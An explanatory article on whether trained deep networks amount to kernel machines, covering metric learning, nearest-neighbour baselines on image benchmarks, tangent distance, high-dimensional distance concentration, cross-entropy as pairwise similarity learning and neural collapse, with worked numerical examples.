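# Do deep networks learn a kernel? What similarity-based accounts of training explain and what they leave out

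## What is a kernel, and what would it mean for a network to learn one?

In machine learning, a kernel is a function that takes two inputs, such as two photographs, and returns a number for how similar they are. A kernel method keeps its training examples and predicts the label of a new input from its similarities to them. A trained deep neural network keeps only numerical weights, but several lines of research describe it as a kernel method whose similarity function is produced by training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, made the boldest version of this claim and took it as a reason to doubt that deep learning works by discovering new representations of data. Other researchers use kernels to study the representations that networks learn.

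### Networks and training

A classifier assigns each input to a class. The input is a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale image. A neural network computes its output f(x; θ) by passing x through a series of layers, each a linear map followed by a simple nonlinear function. The numbers in the linear maps are the weights, written together as θ, and each layer's outputs are its activations. With two classes, a single output number is enough, and its sign gives the class.

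Training adjusts the weights. A loss function L(θ) measures how far the outputs on the training examples lie from the correct labels, and gradient descent repeats the update

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that nothing in this procedure is hidden: an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. The trouble is complexity, because millions or billions of weights interact nonlinearly. Kernel methods, by contrast, have solutions that fit on one line, which is much of their appeal to theorists.

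### Neighbours and metrics

The simplest way to predict by similarity is the nearest-neighbour rule. *Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification using Curved Mahalanobis Distances* (2016) describes a version that finds the k training points closest to a new input, called the query, and gives the query their most common label. The rule has no weights to fit, and its predictions depend on how "closest" is defined.

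A nearest-neighbor classifier with k = 1 has two training points, (1, 0) labeled + and (0, 1) labeled −, and a query at (0.6, 0.8). The squared Euclidean distance from the query is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 to the + point and 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 to the − point, so the classifier predicts −. If the second axis counts a tenth as much in the squared distance, the distances become 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224 and 0.36 + 0.004 = 0.364, and the prediction changes to +. Learning a metric means choosing such weights from data.

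The general form of this weighting is the Mahalanobis metric,

d_M(x, x')² = (x − x')ᵀ M (x − x'),

where M is a symmetric matrix that never yields a negative squared distance. In the example M has 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Off-diagonal entries let M stretch or shrink oblique directions as well, for instance the direction in which two neighbouring pixels brighten together. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013), in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, note that the name has drifted. Mahalanobis's distance of 1936 used one particular matrix, the inverse of the covariance of the inputs, which anyone can compute without seeing a label. Researchers in metric learning kept the name for any admissible M, including one fitted to the labels, and that later usage is the relevant one here.

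Any such M factors as LᵀL, where L is a linear map, so the Mahalanobis distance between x and x' is the ordinary Euclidean distance between Lx and Lx'. In the example, L leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by √0.1, about 0.32. If M has low rank, L maps some directions to zero.

Large margin nearest neighbour, one of the most widely used algorithms in the survey by Bellet and colleagues, finds M by first picking a few nearby points of the same class for each training point. It then searches for the M that keeps those neighbours close, with a penalty whenever a point of another class comes within a margin of them. The algorithm picks the initial neighbours by plain Euclidean distance, so a poor starting metric can lead to a poor learned one. A single M also applies the same weights everywhere in the input space, so it cannot make the second axis important for some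 inputs and irrelevant for others. A nonlinear map in place of L, such as a network's layers, can do this.

### Kernels and feature maps

Similarity and distance are two views of the same geometry. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, define a kernel as a function of two inputs that equals an inner product,

K(x, x') = ⟨φ(x), φ(x')⟩,

where the feature map φ turns each input into a vector, its feature vector. For two-dimensional inputs, the squared inner product (x₁x₁' + x₂x₂')² is a kernel. Multiplying it out shows that φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²) is a feature map for it. So is the four-entry vector (x₁², x₁x₂, x₁x₂, x₂²), which gives the same number for every pair of inputs. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) states the general fact: a given kernel usually has more than one feature map. The kernel fixes lengths and angles among the feature vectors,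 and leaves open the coordinates in which to write them.

A kernel can be computed without writing down the feature vectors. The Gaussian kernel, K(x, x') = exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2σ²), corresponds to feature vectors with infinitely many entries, yet evaluating it takes only one distance and one exponential. An algorithm that uses feature vectors only through their inner products can therefore run on kernel values alone, a substitution called the kernel trick.

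Every kernel gives a distance. Expanding the squared length of φ(x) − φ(x') yields

d² = K(x, x) + K(x', x') − 2K(x, x').

A kernel k defines a squared distance between two inputs, k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x'). For the inner product xᵀx', this is squared Euclidean distance. For xᵀMx', it is squared Mahalanobis distance, so learning M means learning a kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, it is 2 − 2 exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2σ²), which increases with Euclidean distance. A nearest-neighbour rule in the Gaussian kernel's infinite-dimensional feature space therefore picks the same neighbours as one on raw pixels, so a rich feature space does not by itself give a better measure of similarity than pixel distance.

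### Kernel ridge regression

Nearest neighbours use a kernel crudely, since a training point either counts or does not. Hofmann and colleagues give a smoother rule as their introductory example: average the feature vectors of each class and assign the query to the class with the closer mean. Worked out in kernel values, the rule compares the query's average similarity to the + examples with its average similarity to the − examples, up to a constant. A kernel machine generalises this by giving each training example its own weight:

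f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

Some versions add a constant or pass the sum through a final nonlinear function. By the representer theorem, the best function that a kernel allows has this form for a broad class of learning problems, even when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. *Geometric Learning with Positively Decomposable Kernels* (2023) uses the theorem to derive its solutions.

Kernel ridge regression is the standard way of choosing the αᵢ. It minimises the squared error on the training labels plus a penalty, of strength δ, on the size of the function. Write K for the Gram matrix, the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, k(x) for the list of similarities between the query and each training example, and y for the list of labels. The solution, as Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data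 statistics*, write it, is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + δI)⁻¹ y,

with I the identity matrix. The inverse accounts for overlap, so that two nearly identical training examples share their influence instead of counting twice. The weights α = (K + δI)⁻¹ y contain no x. One computes them once, from the training set, and they serve for every query.

We can apply the formula to the two-point example, with labels +1 and −1, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 and no penalty. The similarity between the training points is 0.37, and the query has similarity 0.67 to the + point and 0.82 to the − point. The weights are +1.58 and −1.58, and the prediction is about −0.2. If the second axis counts a tenth as much, the query's similarities become 0.89 and 0.83 and the prediction becomes about +0.1, so changing the metric changes the predicted label, as it did with the nearest neighbour.

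The Gram matrix also shows which patterns of labels a kernel fits easily. Its eigenvectors are patterns over the training set that the matrix only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. The unweighted example has one pattern in which both points have the same label, with eigenvalue 1.37, and one in which their labels are opposite, with eigenvalue 0.63. On the training points, ridge regression recovers a fraction λ/(λ + δ) of a pattern with eigenvalue λ. At δ = 0.63 it recovers 68 per cent of the first pattern and half of the second. Karkada and colleagues explain that the eigenvalues are the variances of the data's feature vectors along their principal components, the directions in which those vectors spread out most. The same idea extends from the training set to all inputs, where the patterns become functions called eigenfunctions.

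No kernel makes every pattern easy to learn. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) defines the learnability of a target function as the overlap between the target and what kernel regression predicts after n examples. For an eigenfunction, learnability ranges from 0 (nothing learned) to 1 (fully learned). The paper proves that the learnabilities over any complete set of independent targets add up to n when δ = 0, and to less when δ is positive. Raising one eigenvalue can only help its own eigenfunction and hurt the others. A good kernel for a task therefore concentrates learnability on the functions the task needs.

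Standard kernels favor some functions over others without regard to the labels. For kernels that treat all input directions alike, such as the Gaussian, Karkada and colleagues found that the eigenfunctions on real image data are close to polynomials along the principal directions of the inputs. The largest eigenvalues tend to belong to low-degree polynomials along high-variance directions. Their formula uses only the covariance of the images and the form of the kernel, and it predicted error curves on image sets including ImageNet. If two classes differ only in a low-variance detail, such a kernel will need many examples to learn the distinction. A kernel that has adapted to the labels might need few, which is the practical reason to care whether networks learn one.

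### The kernels inside a network, and three claims about them

A network has at least three kernels. The representation kernel is the inner product of two inputs' activations at a chosen layer. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses it to characterise how a network measures similarity. The tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights, evaluated at two inputs. It governs how a training error at one input changes the output at another. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as training carrying "loss information" from training points to a test point. The path kernel, introduced by Domingos, is the tangent kernel summed along the path the weights take during training.

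"The network learns a kernel" can then mean three things of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that one can extract a kernel from a trained network. This is true almost by definition, because any layer's activations form a feature vector, and inner products of feature vectors are a kernel. But the same holds for an untrained network with random weights, so the existence of the kernel is no evidence of learning. It is more informative to measure how the extracted kernel differs from the same layer's kernel before training, and how well its similarities match the labels.

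A stronger claim is that the kernel reproduces the network's predictions. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, make this precise by asking whether there is a kernel K for which the trained network is approximately Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with coefficients αᵢ that depend only on the training data. The coefficients in Domingos's construction vary with the query, as he acknowledges in a remark in his paper, so Atanasov and colleagues do not count the construction as a kernel method in the traditional sense.

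*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) gives an example of evidence that a kernel reproduces a network. The network predicts a critical temperature with an error of 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression has an error of 2.24 kelvin with the trained network's tangent kernel and 21.7 kelvin with the tangent kernel from before training, so nearly all of the useful similarity structure arose in training. Similar errors are weaker evidence of reproduction than matching predictions, because two models can be wrong by the same amount on different materials. A strict test compares the two models' outputs on each query.

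Kernel regression can also easily reproduce a network's predictions if we may choose any kernel. *On Kernel Regression with Data-Dependent Kernels* (Simon, 2022) derives the best possible kernel for someone who picks it after seeing the labels. Regression with that kernel returns the ideal prediction, but its Gram matrix on the training set is just a table of products of labels, and computing the kernel elsewhere requires already knowing the ideal prediction. A similar construction works for any network f that fits its training labels exactly. If we define K(x, x') = f(x)f(x'), kernel regression without a penalty gives back f, whatever f is. A match is informative only when the kernel has an independent definition, as the tangent kernel does, and this kernel is built from the network's own outputs.

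The strongest claim is that the kernel explains the network's features. A "feature" here is a property of the input that the network represents internally as a direction in activation space, a subspace, or a single neuron; an entry of a feature map need not be a feature in this sense. Explaining the features means deriving from the architecture, the data and the training rule why these properties emerged and others did not. A kernel computed after training records the outcome of that process, not its cause. The kernel also does not determine which coordinates the network uses, as the two feature maps for the squared inner product showed, so it may provide no information about individual neurons even where it gives the similarities exactly.

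One of the stronger claims can hold where another fails completely. Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem about networks whose weights barely move may explain why training converges without explaining feature learning. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but according to Simon and colleagues, they all agree that it at least requires training to change the hidden activations. In one much-studied limit of infinitely wide networks, the activations change only negligibly and, for least-squares training in small steps, the trained network is exactly a kernel ridge regression. The kernel then reproduces every prediction, even though no feature learning has occurred.

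## How far does plain pixel distance get on image benchmarks?

Claims that a network has learned a similarity function need a baseline, and the usual one is Euclidean distance between raw pixels. Three benchmarks show how good that baseline is. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but contains product photographs from the online shop Zalando. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of animals and vehicles, in colour at 32 × 32 pixels. Each benchmark has ten classes of equal or nearly equal size, so guessing is right about 10 per cent of the time.

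### Nearest-neighbour scores

*THE MNIST DATABASE* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) lists error rates of 5.0 and 3.09 per cent for two nearest-neighbour results using Euclidean distance on unprocessed digits. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) reports accuracies between 83.9 and 85.2 per cent on the dataset of that name, depending on how many neighbours vote and how their votes are weighted. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls to 35.4 per cent, according to *Image Classfication*, a copy of the notes for Stanford's CS231n course.

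Trained networks do much better on all three. *A Voting Approach for Explainable Classification with Rule Learning* (2023) lists the best results at the time as 99.91 per cent on MNIST, from an ensemble of convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters at every position in the image), and 96.91 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011) listed the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 as about 80 per cent, and large networks have since passed 99 per cent.

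| Benchmark | Guessing | Nearest neighbours, pixel distance | Best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 95.0–96.9% | 99.91% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 83.9–85.2% | 96.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 35.4% | over 99% |

Nearest neighbours can beat a neural network. In the MNIST list, a network with one hidden layer of 300 units had an error of 4.7 per cent, higher than that of the better of the two nearest-neighbour results.

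Pixel distance accounts for only part of the shortfall. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel is a kernel machine that fits weights to the training examples, and its predictions depend on the images only through their pixel distances. It had an error of 1.4 per cent on MNIST and, in tests by Xiao and colleagues, an accuracy of 89.7 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Fitting the weights therefore removed more than half of the nearest-neighbour errors on MNIST and nearly a third on Fashion-MNIST, without changing the pixel metric.

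### Why digits are easy and photographs are hard

MNIST's creators removed much of the variation that pixel distance handles badly by scaling every digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and placing its centre of mass at the centre of the image. LeCun and colleagues report that centring the digits by their bounding box instead lowers the error of methods such as nearest neighbours. Xiao and colleagues prepared the Zalando photographs in a similar way. They trimmed the margins, scaled the longer side to 28 pixels, centred the product on a plain background, and left out white products because these barely stood out from it.

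A small example shows why alignment matters so much. In an 8 × 8 image that is zero except for a vertical line of eight pixels with value 1, moving the line one pixel to the right changes the eight pixels it left and the eight it now covers by 1 each, so the squared distance between the old and new images is 16. The squared distance from the original to a blank image is only 8, so a nearest-neighbour search would match the original to the blank rather than to the shifted line. Moving the line four pixels instead of one also gives 16, so the distance does not depend on how far the line moves.

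Pixel distance handles small shifts better when lines are thicker. If a line is eight pixels long and three wide, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 16 pixels, while erasing it changes 24, so the shifted line is nearer to the original than a blank image is. Pen strokes in MNIST are mostly a few pixels wide, and centring keeps the remaining shifts small. Even so, as *MNIST Dataset Classification Utilizing k-NN Classifier with Modified Sliding-window Metric* (2018) points out, two images of the same digit can be farther apart than images of two different digits, because people write a digit with different shapes and slants.

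The photographs in CIFAR-10 are not aligned this way. A dog can be anywhere in the frame, at any size, facing either way. Pixel distance also gives each pixel of background the same weight as each pixel of the dog, so a brown dog on grass may well be nearer to a brown horse on grass than to another dog on a sofa. *Learning a metric for class-conditional KNN* (2016) treats it as well known that images people find similar may be far apart in pixel space.

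### Better distances

The simplest fix is blurring, which spreads each pixel of the thin line over three columns, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The line's squared distance then falls to 2 for its shifted copy and 3 for the blank, so the shifted copy becomes the nearest neighbour. A copy shifted by two pixels is still farther away than the blank, at a squared distance of 5.

On MNIST, Kenneth Wilder of the University of Chicago reduced the nearest-neighbour error from 3.09 to 1.80 per cent by straightening slanted digits, removing noise and blurring the images. *Improving the accuracy of nearest-neighbor classification using principled construction and stochastic sampling* (2018) found that coarse-graining the digits, which discards fine detail much as blurring does, did not reduce accuracy and often improved it.

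Blurring is a linear map, so the distance between blurred images is a Mahalanobis distance. No Mahalanobis distance can be both fully shift-invariant and useful. An image with a single bright pixel and its copy shifted by one pixel differ by −1 at one position and +1 at the next. If the metric assigns zero length to every such difference, it also assigns zero length to every weighted sum of them. Any two images with the same total brightness differ by such a sum, so the metric could distinguish images only by their total brightness. Full shift invariance therefore requires a distance that depends on the images nonlinearly.

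Tangent distance, which Patrice Simard and colleagues introduced in the early 1990s, is a distance of this kind. As a digit gradually shifts, rotates or thickens, its image traces out a curved surface in pixel space. Ideally one would measure the shortest distance between the surfaces belonging to two images, but this is expensive. Tangent distance replaces each surface with its flat approximation at the image:

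d_T(x, x')² = min over a, b of ‖(x + Ta) − (x' + T'b)‖².

The columns of T are the derivatives of x with respect to each transformation, the columns of T' are the same for x', and the lists a and b give the amount of each transformation. The expression inside the norm is linear in a and b, so minimizing it is an ordinary least-squares problem. For the blurred line, if horizontal shift is the only transformation and its derivative at each pixel is estimated from the two neighbouring pixels, the squared distance to the shifted copy falls from 2 to about 0.2, while the squared distance to the blank stays at 3. The flat approximation is accurate only for small transformations, which is partly an advantage, since a large enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9.

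LeCun's group obtained an MNIST error of 5.0 per cent with Euclidean distance on raw digits and 2.4 per cent on straightened ones. With tangent distance, on images reduced to 16 × 16 pixels, the group obtained 1.1 per cent.

Deformation-tolerant matching goes further by letting different parts of the image move by different amounts. In its basic form, each pixel of one image may match the most similar pixel within a small window of the other. Keysers and colleagues reached an error of 0.54 per cent with a method of this type, and 0.52 per cent with a version that limits how independently neighbouring pixels can move. In the list, the best error is 0.8 per cent for a single LeNet-5, the convolutional network of LeCun's group, and 0.23 per cent for a committee of 35 later convolutional networks.

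Nearest neighbours with a well-designed distance therefore beat a well-known trained network on this benchmark. But people first worked out which changes don't alter which digit an image shows, and built them into the distance. Doing the same for dogs would mean listing the changes in pose, lighting, breed and background that an image can undergo and still show a dog.

### More data

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, relied on simple distances and a very large number of examples. They collected 79,302,017 colour photographs from the web using search engines, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels, and labelled each with the noun they had searched for to find it. The 75,062 nouns came from WordNet, a lexical database that arranges words in a hierarchy. CIFAR-10 is a small, relabelled sample of this collection.

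Past the first hundred results of a search, only about 44 per cent of the labels were correct. To average out the mistakes, the researchers let the 80 nearest neighbours of a query vote. Each vote also counted towards the broader categories above the neighbour's label, so a neighbour labelled "chemist" was also a vote for "person".

The measure for each category was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random image from the category ranks above a random image outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. With the full collection, the results were 0.87 for people, 0.85 for cars, 0.75 for animals and 0.70 for birds. On images from a web search for "person", the method was about as good as a dedicated face detector that used the full-resolution pictures.

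People were a favourable case because they appeared in 23 per cent of the collection. Most categories are rare, and Torralba and colleagues concluded that these would need more sophisticated models. Matches also improved only with the logarithm of the number of images, so each equal gain required multiplying the size of the collection by the same factor. Even with all 79 million images, letting each pixel move within a 5 × 5 window gave better results than plain pixel distance.

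### Does high dimension explain the failure?

A 32 × 32 colour image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and distances in such spaces can behave strangely. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general result about this. Fix the number of data points and let the number of dimensions m grow. Suppose that the distance from the query to a random data point, divided by its average, has a variance that goes to zero. Then for every ε > 0,

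P[D_max ≤ (1 + ε) D_min] → 1,

where D_min and D_max are the distances to the nearest and farthest data points. The proof is short. Each distance divided by the average tends to 1, so the smallest and the largest of them do too, and so does their ratio.

If pixel values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two images with m pixel values averages m/6, with a standard deviation of about 1.2/√m times that average. At 3,072 dimensions the standard deviation is about 2 per cent of the average, so almost all pairs of random images are about equally far apart. In a simulation by Beyer and colleagues with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was already only four times as far away as the nearest at 20 dimensions.

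Nearest neighbours is useful on MNIST even though the images have 784 dimensions, so pixel count alone doesn't determine whether the method works. Beyer and colleagues describe exceptions to their own result about high-dimensional data. Data that vary in only two independent ways behave like two-dimensional data no matter how many coordinates each point has, and a query inside a tight cluster has neighbours that are clearly closer than the other points.

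Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, proved a converse: if the relative variance does not go to zero, the nearest and farthest distances remain distinct. They applied it to data in which each coordinate combines shared factors with its own noise. Distances stay spread out as long as the total contribution of the shared factors grows at least as fast as that of the noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show the same surface, so they have much in common, and raising the resolution adds pixels that largely repeat existing ones.

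Torralba and colleagues calculated that about 10^7400 different 32 × 32 images are possible. Nearly all of them look like noise, and natural images are a tiny fraction. The team expected a third of the photographs in their collection to have a neighbour with a pixel correlation above 0.8. Among 79 million images of independent random pixels, the best match would have a correlation of only about 0.1.

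*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated that between 26 and 43 variables are needed to describe the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although each image has 150,528 pixel values.

Intrinsic dimension does not account for the gap between the benchmarks either. *DeepSat* (2015) estimated it at 16 for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10. Such estimates vary with the method, but a difference of one dimension could hardly reduce accuracy from 97 to 35 per cent. If distances had concentrated completely, accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have fallen to chance, which is 10 per cent. More likely, the nearest image on CIFAR-10 is often near because of something unrelated to its class, such as its background.

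### Local kernels and labels that vary a lot

*The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines* (Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, 2005) shifted attention from the number of dimensions to how the labels vary. A kernel is local if it is close to zero for any two inputs that are far apart, as the Gaussian kernel is. A kernel machine that uses Gaussians of one width, centred on k training examples, can change sign at most 2k times along any straight line through the input space. So if the correct labels change sign 2k times along some line, the machine needs at least k examples, even if the changes are perfectly regular.

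Parity is the most extreme example from Bengio and colleagues. The label of a string of d bits is +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Flipping any one bit changes the label, so a string's nearest neighbours all have the opposite label. Bengio and colleagues proved that a kernel machine using Gaussians of a single width, centred on bit strings, needs at least 2^(d−1) of them to label every string correctly. For 20 bits that is 524,288 Gaussians, although one line of code can compute parity.

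The thin line has a milder version of this problem. Its eight positions in the 8 × 8 image are all at squared distance 16 from one another, so under a narrow Gaussian kernel they are effectively unrelated patterns, and the training set must include an example of each. Two independent objects with eight positions each give 64 combinations to cover, and variation in pose, lighting and background multiplies that number further.

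The theorem has limited relevance to image benchmarks. Its bound for parity assumes that the Gaussians are centred on data points, and Bengio and colleagues note that d + 1 Gaussians are enough if they can be placed anywhere. Real image classes also don't vary the way parity does. The classical theory implies that a broad class of local methods needs roughly 100^((4+d)/5) examples in d dimensions to match the error from 100 examples in one dimension. With d = 16, the *DeepSat* estimate for MNIST, that is a hundred million examples. Nearest neighbours classify MNIST digits well with 60,000, presumably because digits of one class form fairly compact groups.

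The argument is also limited to kernels that are local in a fixed metric. The kernel f(x)f(x') from the previous section, with parity as f, would learn parity from a single example, but it has the answer built in. Scores for kernels derived from networks give more direct evidence about whether training can find a suitable kernel without having the answer built in.

An accurate photograph classifier must give the same label to many images that are far apart in pixel distance, but it need not do so by comparing images with examples. For instance, a program can detect a vertical line in the 8 × 8 image by adding up the pixels in each column and taking the largest sum, which is 8 for a vertical line in any column, 1 for a horizontal line and 0 for a blank image. This works wherever the line is, without storing an example or computing a distance. One could then define two images as similar when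 their largest column sums are close, and nearest neighbours would also classify the lines correctly, but only because the column sums already separate vertical lines from horizontal ones.

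## Can a trained classifier be read as measuring distance in a learned space?

The last step of a standard classifier looks like a comparison. The earlier layers turn an input x into a final hidden vector h(x), and the last layer holds a weight vector w_c and a number b_c, the bias, for each class c. The network predicts the class with the largest score,

s_c(x) = w_c · h(x) + b_c.

An inner product measures similarity, so one can describe the network as comparing the input with one stored vector per class. Whether this comparison measures distance depends on the lengths of the vectors and on the biases.

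### When the largest score means the nearest vector

The squared distance from h to a class vector is

‖h − w_c‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 w_c · h + ‖w_c‖².

In the squared distance ‖h − w_c‖², the term ‖h‖² is the same for every class, so the nearest class vector is the one with the largest value of w_c · h − ‖w_c‖²/2. The network picks the class with the largest value of w_c · h + b_c. The two rules therefore agree whenever b_c equals −‖w_c‖²/2 plus a constant shared by all classes. If the class vectors have equal lengths, the rules agree if the biases are also equal.

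A long class vector can have the highest score even when it is far from h, the network's representation of the input. For example, suppose h = (1, 0.2), the class vectors are (1, 0) for A and (2, 2) for B, and there are no biases. The scores are 1 for A and 2.4 for B, so the network predicts B, although the squared distance from h is 0.04 to A's vector and 4.24 to B's. A large bias can have the same effect.

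The agreement can always be restored by adding a coordinate t_c to each class vector and a zero in the same position to every h. The scores stay the same, but the squared length of each class vector becomes ‖w_c‖² + t_c². Setting t_c² = C − ‖w_c‖² − 2b_c, with C large enough that no t_c² is negative, meets the condition. In the example, C = 8 gives A an extra coordinate of √7 and B one of 0. The squared distances to A and B become 7.04 and 4.24, so B is now nearer.

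Any network with a linear last layer, trained or not, picks the stored vector nearest to its hidden vector. But the stored vectors may lie far from every hidden vector the network can produce.

### Every classifier has a similarity

This reading does not require the last layer. The kernel f(x)f(x') from the first section exists for any function f. With several classes, let K(x, x') be 1 if a classifier puts both inputs in the same class and 0 otherwise. If the classifier gets its training examples right and every class appears among them, nearest neighbours under this kernel reproduce all its predictions. This holds even for a lookup table that memorises the training labels and assigns classes to all other images at random.

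Random forests give a less artificial case. A forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts inputs into groups, its leaves, by asking a series of questions about them. Leo Breiman, who introduced the method, defined the proximity of two inputs as the fraction of trees in which they reach the same leaf. This is a kernel whose feature vector has one entry for each leaf. Suppose that every tree sees the whole training set and predicts the average label in the leaf, and that the forest averages its B trees. Then the prediction is exactly

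f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with K(x, x') = (1/B) Σ_b 1[same leaf in tree b] / n_b(x),

where n_b(x) is the number of training examples in the leaf that x reaches. The forest is a kernel machine with the labels as its weights. Its proximities can be useful, for instance for finding outliers, but they are a by-product of the questions in the trees. Someone who wanted to know why the forest finds two patients similar would look at those questions.

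So saying that a network measures distance is informative only if its distances have properties that these constructions do not guarantee. For instance, each class vector might lie among the examples of its class, or new inputs might lie near training examples that resemble them in ways the labels do not encode.

### Training a distance on purpose

Researchers in metric learning train for such properties directly. Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, replaced the hard choice of a nearest neighbour with a random one. Point i picks point j with probability

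p_ij = exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axⱼ‖²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axₖ‖²),

and takes over its label. The algorithm adjusts the matrix A by gradient steps to maximise the expected number of training points that get the right label. A hard choice would not allow this, because the set of neighbours jumps as A changes. The result is a Mahalanobis metric with M = AᵀA.

The large-margin method from the first section uses the same kind of metric. *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification* (Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul, 2005) reports that the method reached an error rate of 1.3 per cent on MNIST, less than half the lower of the two raw-pixel error rates.

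Goldberger and colleagues pointed out that any network trainable by gradients could replace the linear map A. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on pairs of face photographs that showed different people with nearly the same head tilt and size. The network learned to place the two faces in such a pair close together on a plane, and it arranged the faces in polar coordinates, with tilt and size as the two variables.

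Siamese networks, two copies of one network with shared weights, generalise this idea. Their usual contrastive loss adds D² for each pair from the same class and max(0, m − D)² for each pair from different classes, where D is the distance between the two output vectors and m is a margin. Without the second term, the network could minimise the loss by mapping every input to one point. A triplet loss takes an anchor, an example of the same class and an example of another class, and penalises the network unless the same-class example is nearer to the anchor than the other example by some margin. This is close to the penalty in the large-margin method, with a network in place of the linear map.

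Ordinary classifiers train on cross-entropy, the average of −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class of example i. Pairs do not appear in it. Boudiaf, Rony and colleagues (2020), in *A unifying mutual information view of metric learning*, argue that it has a pairwise loss behind it. The simplest version of their argument sets each class vector to the sum of the hidden vectors hᵢ of that class, divided by the number of examples n. Without biases, cross-entropy then becomes

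−(1/n²) Σᵢ Σ_{j: yⱼ=yᵢ} hᵢ·hⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_c exp((1/n) Σ_{j: yⱼ=c} hᵢ·hⱼ).

Everything in this formula is an inner product of two examples' hidden vectors, which is a value of the last hidden layer's representation kernel. The first term falls when examples of the same class become more similar. The second rises with similarity to any class, so minimizing it pushes examples apart.

Actual class vectors need not equal these sums. To cover the general case, Boudiaf and colleagues split cross-entropy into two parts by adding and subtracting a penalty on the class vectors, then replace each part with its value at the class vectors that are optimal for it. This works for the first part, where the optimum is again proportional to the class sums. The second part has no minimum over all class vectors jointly, because adding the same vector to each of them leaves the predictions unchanged, and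 the subtracted penalty goes to minus infinity as that vector grows. Boudiaf and colleagues call the result an approximate bound, and it is best taken as a strong similarity between the two kinds of loss.

Their experiments support the likeness. On a benchmark of 200 bird species, they measured how often an image's nearest neighbour in the learned space showed the same species. Plain cross-entropy training reached 69.2 per cent, against 65.9 per cent for the best of the earlier methods in their comparison, most of which used losses on pairs or triplets. They attribute the advantage to easier optimisation, because methods that train on pairs must search for informative pairs.

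### Neural collapse

Globerson and Roweis (2005), in *Metric Learning by Collapsing Classes*, built a metric by trying to map every class to a single point, infinitely far from the others. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that ordinary classifiers drift towards a similar arrangement without any such instruction. They trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven image datasets, with the same number of examples in each class. Training went on long after the networks had classified practically all training images correctly. For each of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, the team kept the learning rate with the best final test error and tracked the last hidden layer. Late in training, four things happened:

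- NC1: the hidden vectors of each class closed in on their mean, μ_c.
- NC2: the class means, measured from the overall mean μ_G, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as widely spread as possible. With C classes the cosine between any two tends to −1/(C − 1), which for ten classes is an angle of about 96 degrees.
- NC3: the class vectors w_c became proportional to μ_c − μ_G.
- NC4: the predictions approached those of a rule that picks the class with the nearest mean.

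NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3 by the derivation above if the biases cancel the overall mean. With w_c = α(μ_c − μ_G) and α positive, the score is then α(μ_c − μ_G) · (h − μ_G) plus a constant that is the same for every class. The centred means have equal lengths, so the class with the largest score is the one whose mean is nearest to h. The stored vectors here are averages of real examples, which gives them a meaning that the extra-coordinate trick cannot.

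Under full collapse, however, the kernel's Gram matrix on the training set shows only which examples share a class. Once the hidden vectors are centred, the inner product of two training examples is r² if they share a class and −r²/(C − 1) if they do not, where r is the common length of the class means and C is the number of classes. The matrix therefore doesn't show whether the network recognises a ship by its hull or by the water around it.

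Collapse also occurs mainly on training data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the spread within classes for several architectures on five datasets. The spread usually became very small for training images but levelled off much higher for test images. As they enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread of test images fell while that of training images rose. New inputs cannot always collapse fully to their correct class means, because a network trained on ten images would then have to be the best possible classifier.

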